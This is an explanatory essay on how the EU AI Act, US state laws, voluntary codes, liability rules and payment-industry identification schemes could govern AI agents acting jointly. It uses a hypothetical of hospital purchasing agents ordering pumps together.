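Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which check that products are safe and legal, generally enforce the rules for high-risk systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. If the same company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office is also responsible for the system under Article 75a, which the Digital Omnibus added.

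The pump order would concern neither, because purchasing is not a high-risk use. Suppose instead that after the high-risk rules take effect, hospitals in Germany, France, Italy and Spain let their agents decide jointly which nurses to dismiss. The German hospital's agent comes from the company that developed its model, while the other three come from small firms that bought their models. Four authorities would share the case. The AI Office would supervise the German agent and all the models, and the French, Italian and Spanish authorities would supervise the other three agents. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the AI Office would need national help to take any coercive step on a member state's territory.

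An investigating authority has strong powers. It can:

- demand full access to documentation and datasets, and in some conditions to source code;
- inspect premises without notice;
- take samples of a product and reverse-engineer them;
- order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and fine it;
- in some cases, ask other companies to block access to the system.

The AI Office has similar powers over providers of the most capable models. But no authority can inspect a log that nobody kept.

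Gardhouse and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "many-hands problem". One company trains the model, another builds the agent, a third deploys it and others supply its tools, so none of them can see or control the whole system. The Act gives separate duties to the first three. Makers of tools often fall outside its main categories, and the Act relies on contracts to make them share information. When several agents interact, understanding what happened takes information that no single company can obtain. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest using the AI Office or another central body to pool the information that authorities already collect.

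Incident reporting has the same problem. A provider must report a serious incident once it can establish a causal link to its system, which is hard when several agents together caused the harm. It must then investigate, but the Act does not specifically require it to report its findings. People harmed by a system can complain to a national authority but cannot sue under the Act, though other laws may let them.

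The authorities may also lack staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025 to cover all its work. METR, which focuses on risks from agents built on the most advanced models, had 30. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earned $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

US state law offers less to inspect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act apply to large developers of advanced models, whatever the models are used for. Both rely mainly on what developers disclose. California requires them to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law covers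 a hospital that only uses an agent, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that both could miss highly capable agents from smaller companies.

Voluntary commitments fill some of these gaps, but only for companies that make and keep them. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign. The code mentions ways to identify agents and monitor incidents, but each signatory decides whether it needs them. Reid and colleagues conclude that where agents compete for a shared resource, shared rules have to impose restraint on everyone, because a company that voluntarily restrains its own agents loses out to companies that don't.

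### Who pays for a defective batch?

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pumps come from a defective batch and injure patients at one hospital. The claims total $600,000. No record survives of which agent chose the supplier, which is now bankrupt. The table compares four possible rules, none of which summarises a particular country's law.

| Who is liable | What patients receive if all four hospitals can pay | What they receive if one hospital can't |
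|---|---|---|
| Only the hospital whose agent chose the supplier | nothing, because they can't prove which it was | nothing |
| Each hospital for its own share | $600,000, with $150,000 from each | $450,000 |
| All four jointly | $600,000 | $600,000, with the other three bearing $200,000 each |
| The marketplace | $600,000 | $600,000, if the marketplace can pay |

Under joint liability, the patients can claim everything from any one hospital, which then has to recover the others' shares. This protects the patients best when there is no marketplace, but it exposes a hospital to a $600,000 claim for a $50,000 saving. If one order in 200 led to such a claim, and the same hospital always paid it in full, its average loss would be $3,000 an order. The coalition would still be worth joining, although a small hospital would need insurance against such a claim.

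Courts have dealt with missing evidence before. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the direction of a third, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless either could show that he had not caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman could not identify which company had made the drug her mother took during pregnancy. The same court allowed her to claim from companies that together had a substantial share of the market, with each liable in proportion to its sales.

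The hunters' case supports joint liability and the drug companies' case supports proportional liability, but neither fits the hospitals exactly. Both hunters had been careless, and the drug companies had all sold the same drug, whereas a hospital whose agent joined a sensible order from a reputable supplier may have done nothing wrong. Without a record, it would then be easier for every hospital to deny that its agent had chosen badly.

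One way to remove that advantage is to presume that any hospital unable to produce its own log chose the supplier. Similarly, under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court presumes that a company's product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce. The directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it would not normally make the hospitals liable as buyers.

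Making the marketplace pay for bad orders would spread the cost. If one order in 200 were bad, the marketplace would have to charge an average of $3,000 per joint order, or $750 per hospital. It could also keep the records that the hospitals lost. But hospitals would have less reason to check the supplier if they knew the marketplace would pay. There might also be no marketplace.

Joint liability seems the best of these options, with a reduction for any hospital that can show from signed records that its agent did not choose the supplier. It compensates the patients and rewards hospitals for keeping those records. A marketplace that recommended or ranked the supplier should share the liability, because it influenced the choice.

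### Would strict rules drive agents elsewhere?

If registration, logging and approval added 1% to the cost of an order, the four hospitals would pay $8,000 more for their pumps. A marketplace with looser rules could offer the same pumps without the charge, and agents can compare marketplaces in seconds. Groups with something to hide would have the strongest reason to leave, so the strict marketplace might end up supervising only the groups that least need supervision.

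The organisations using the agents still depend on companies they can't easily avoid. A hospital has to pay for its pumps and insure itself, and a supplier wants to keep its largest customers. If an insurer charged an extra 2% to cover orders by unidentified agents, the hospitals would pay $16,000 to avoid the $8,000. A large buyer could also refuse to negotiate with any agent without a verified principal.

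Payment firms have begun to build systems that identify purchases made by AI agents. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards. It shows the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. However, payment firms may still accept purchases from unidentified agents, because they earn money from the transactions they accept.

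The spread of website certificates shows how such pressure can work. Let's Encrypt made certificates free, and browsers began to warn people about sites without them. From 2018, Google's Chrome labelled every unencrypted site "not secure". Site owners could not avoid the browsers, and complying cost them little.

The same pressure would do less to prevent harms that involve no unusual payment. An agent can give away a secret without buying anything, and the German petrol stations raised their margins under their own names.

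Refusing unidentified agents could also hurt organisations that have done nothing wrong. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but Reid and colleagues note that people who run an agent on their own computers have no comparable issuer. If payment firms and insurers started refusing unidentified agents before a free issuer existed, a small clinic that ran its own purchasing agent might be unable to buy supplies through it.
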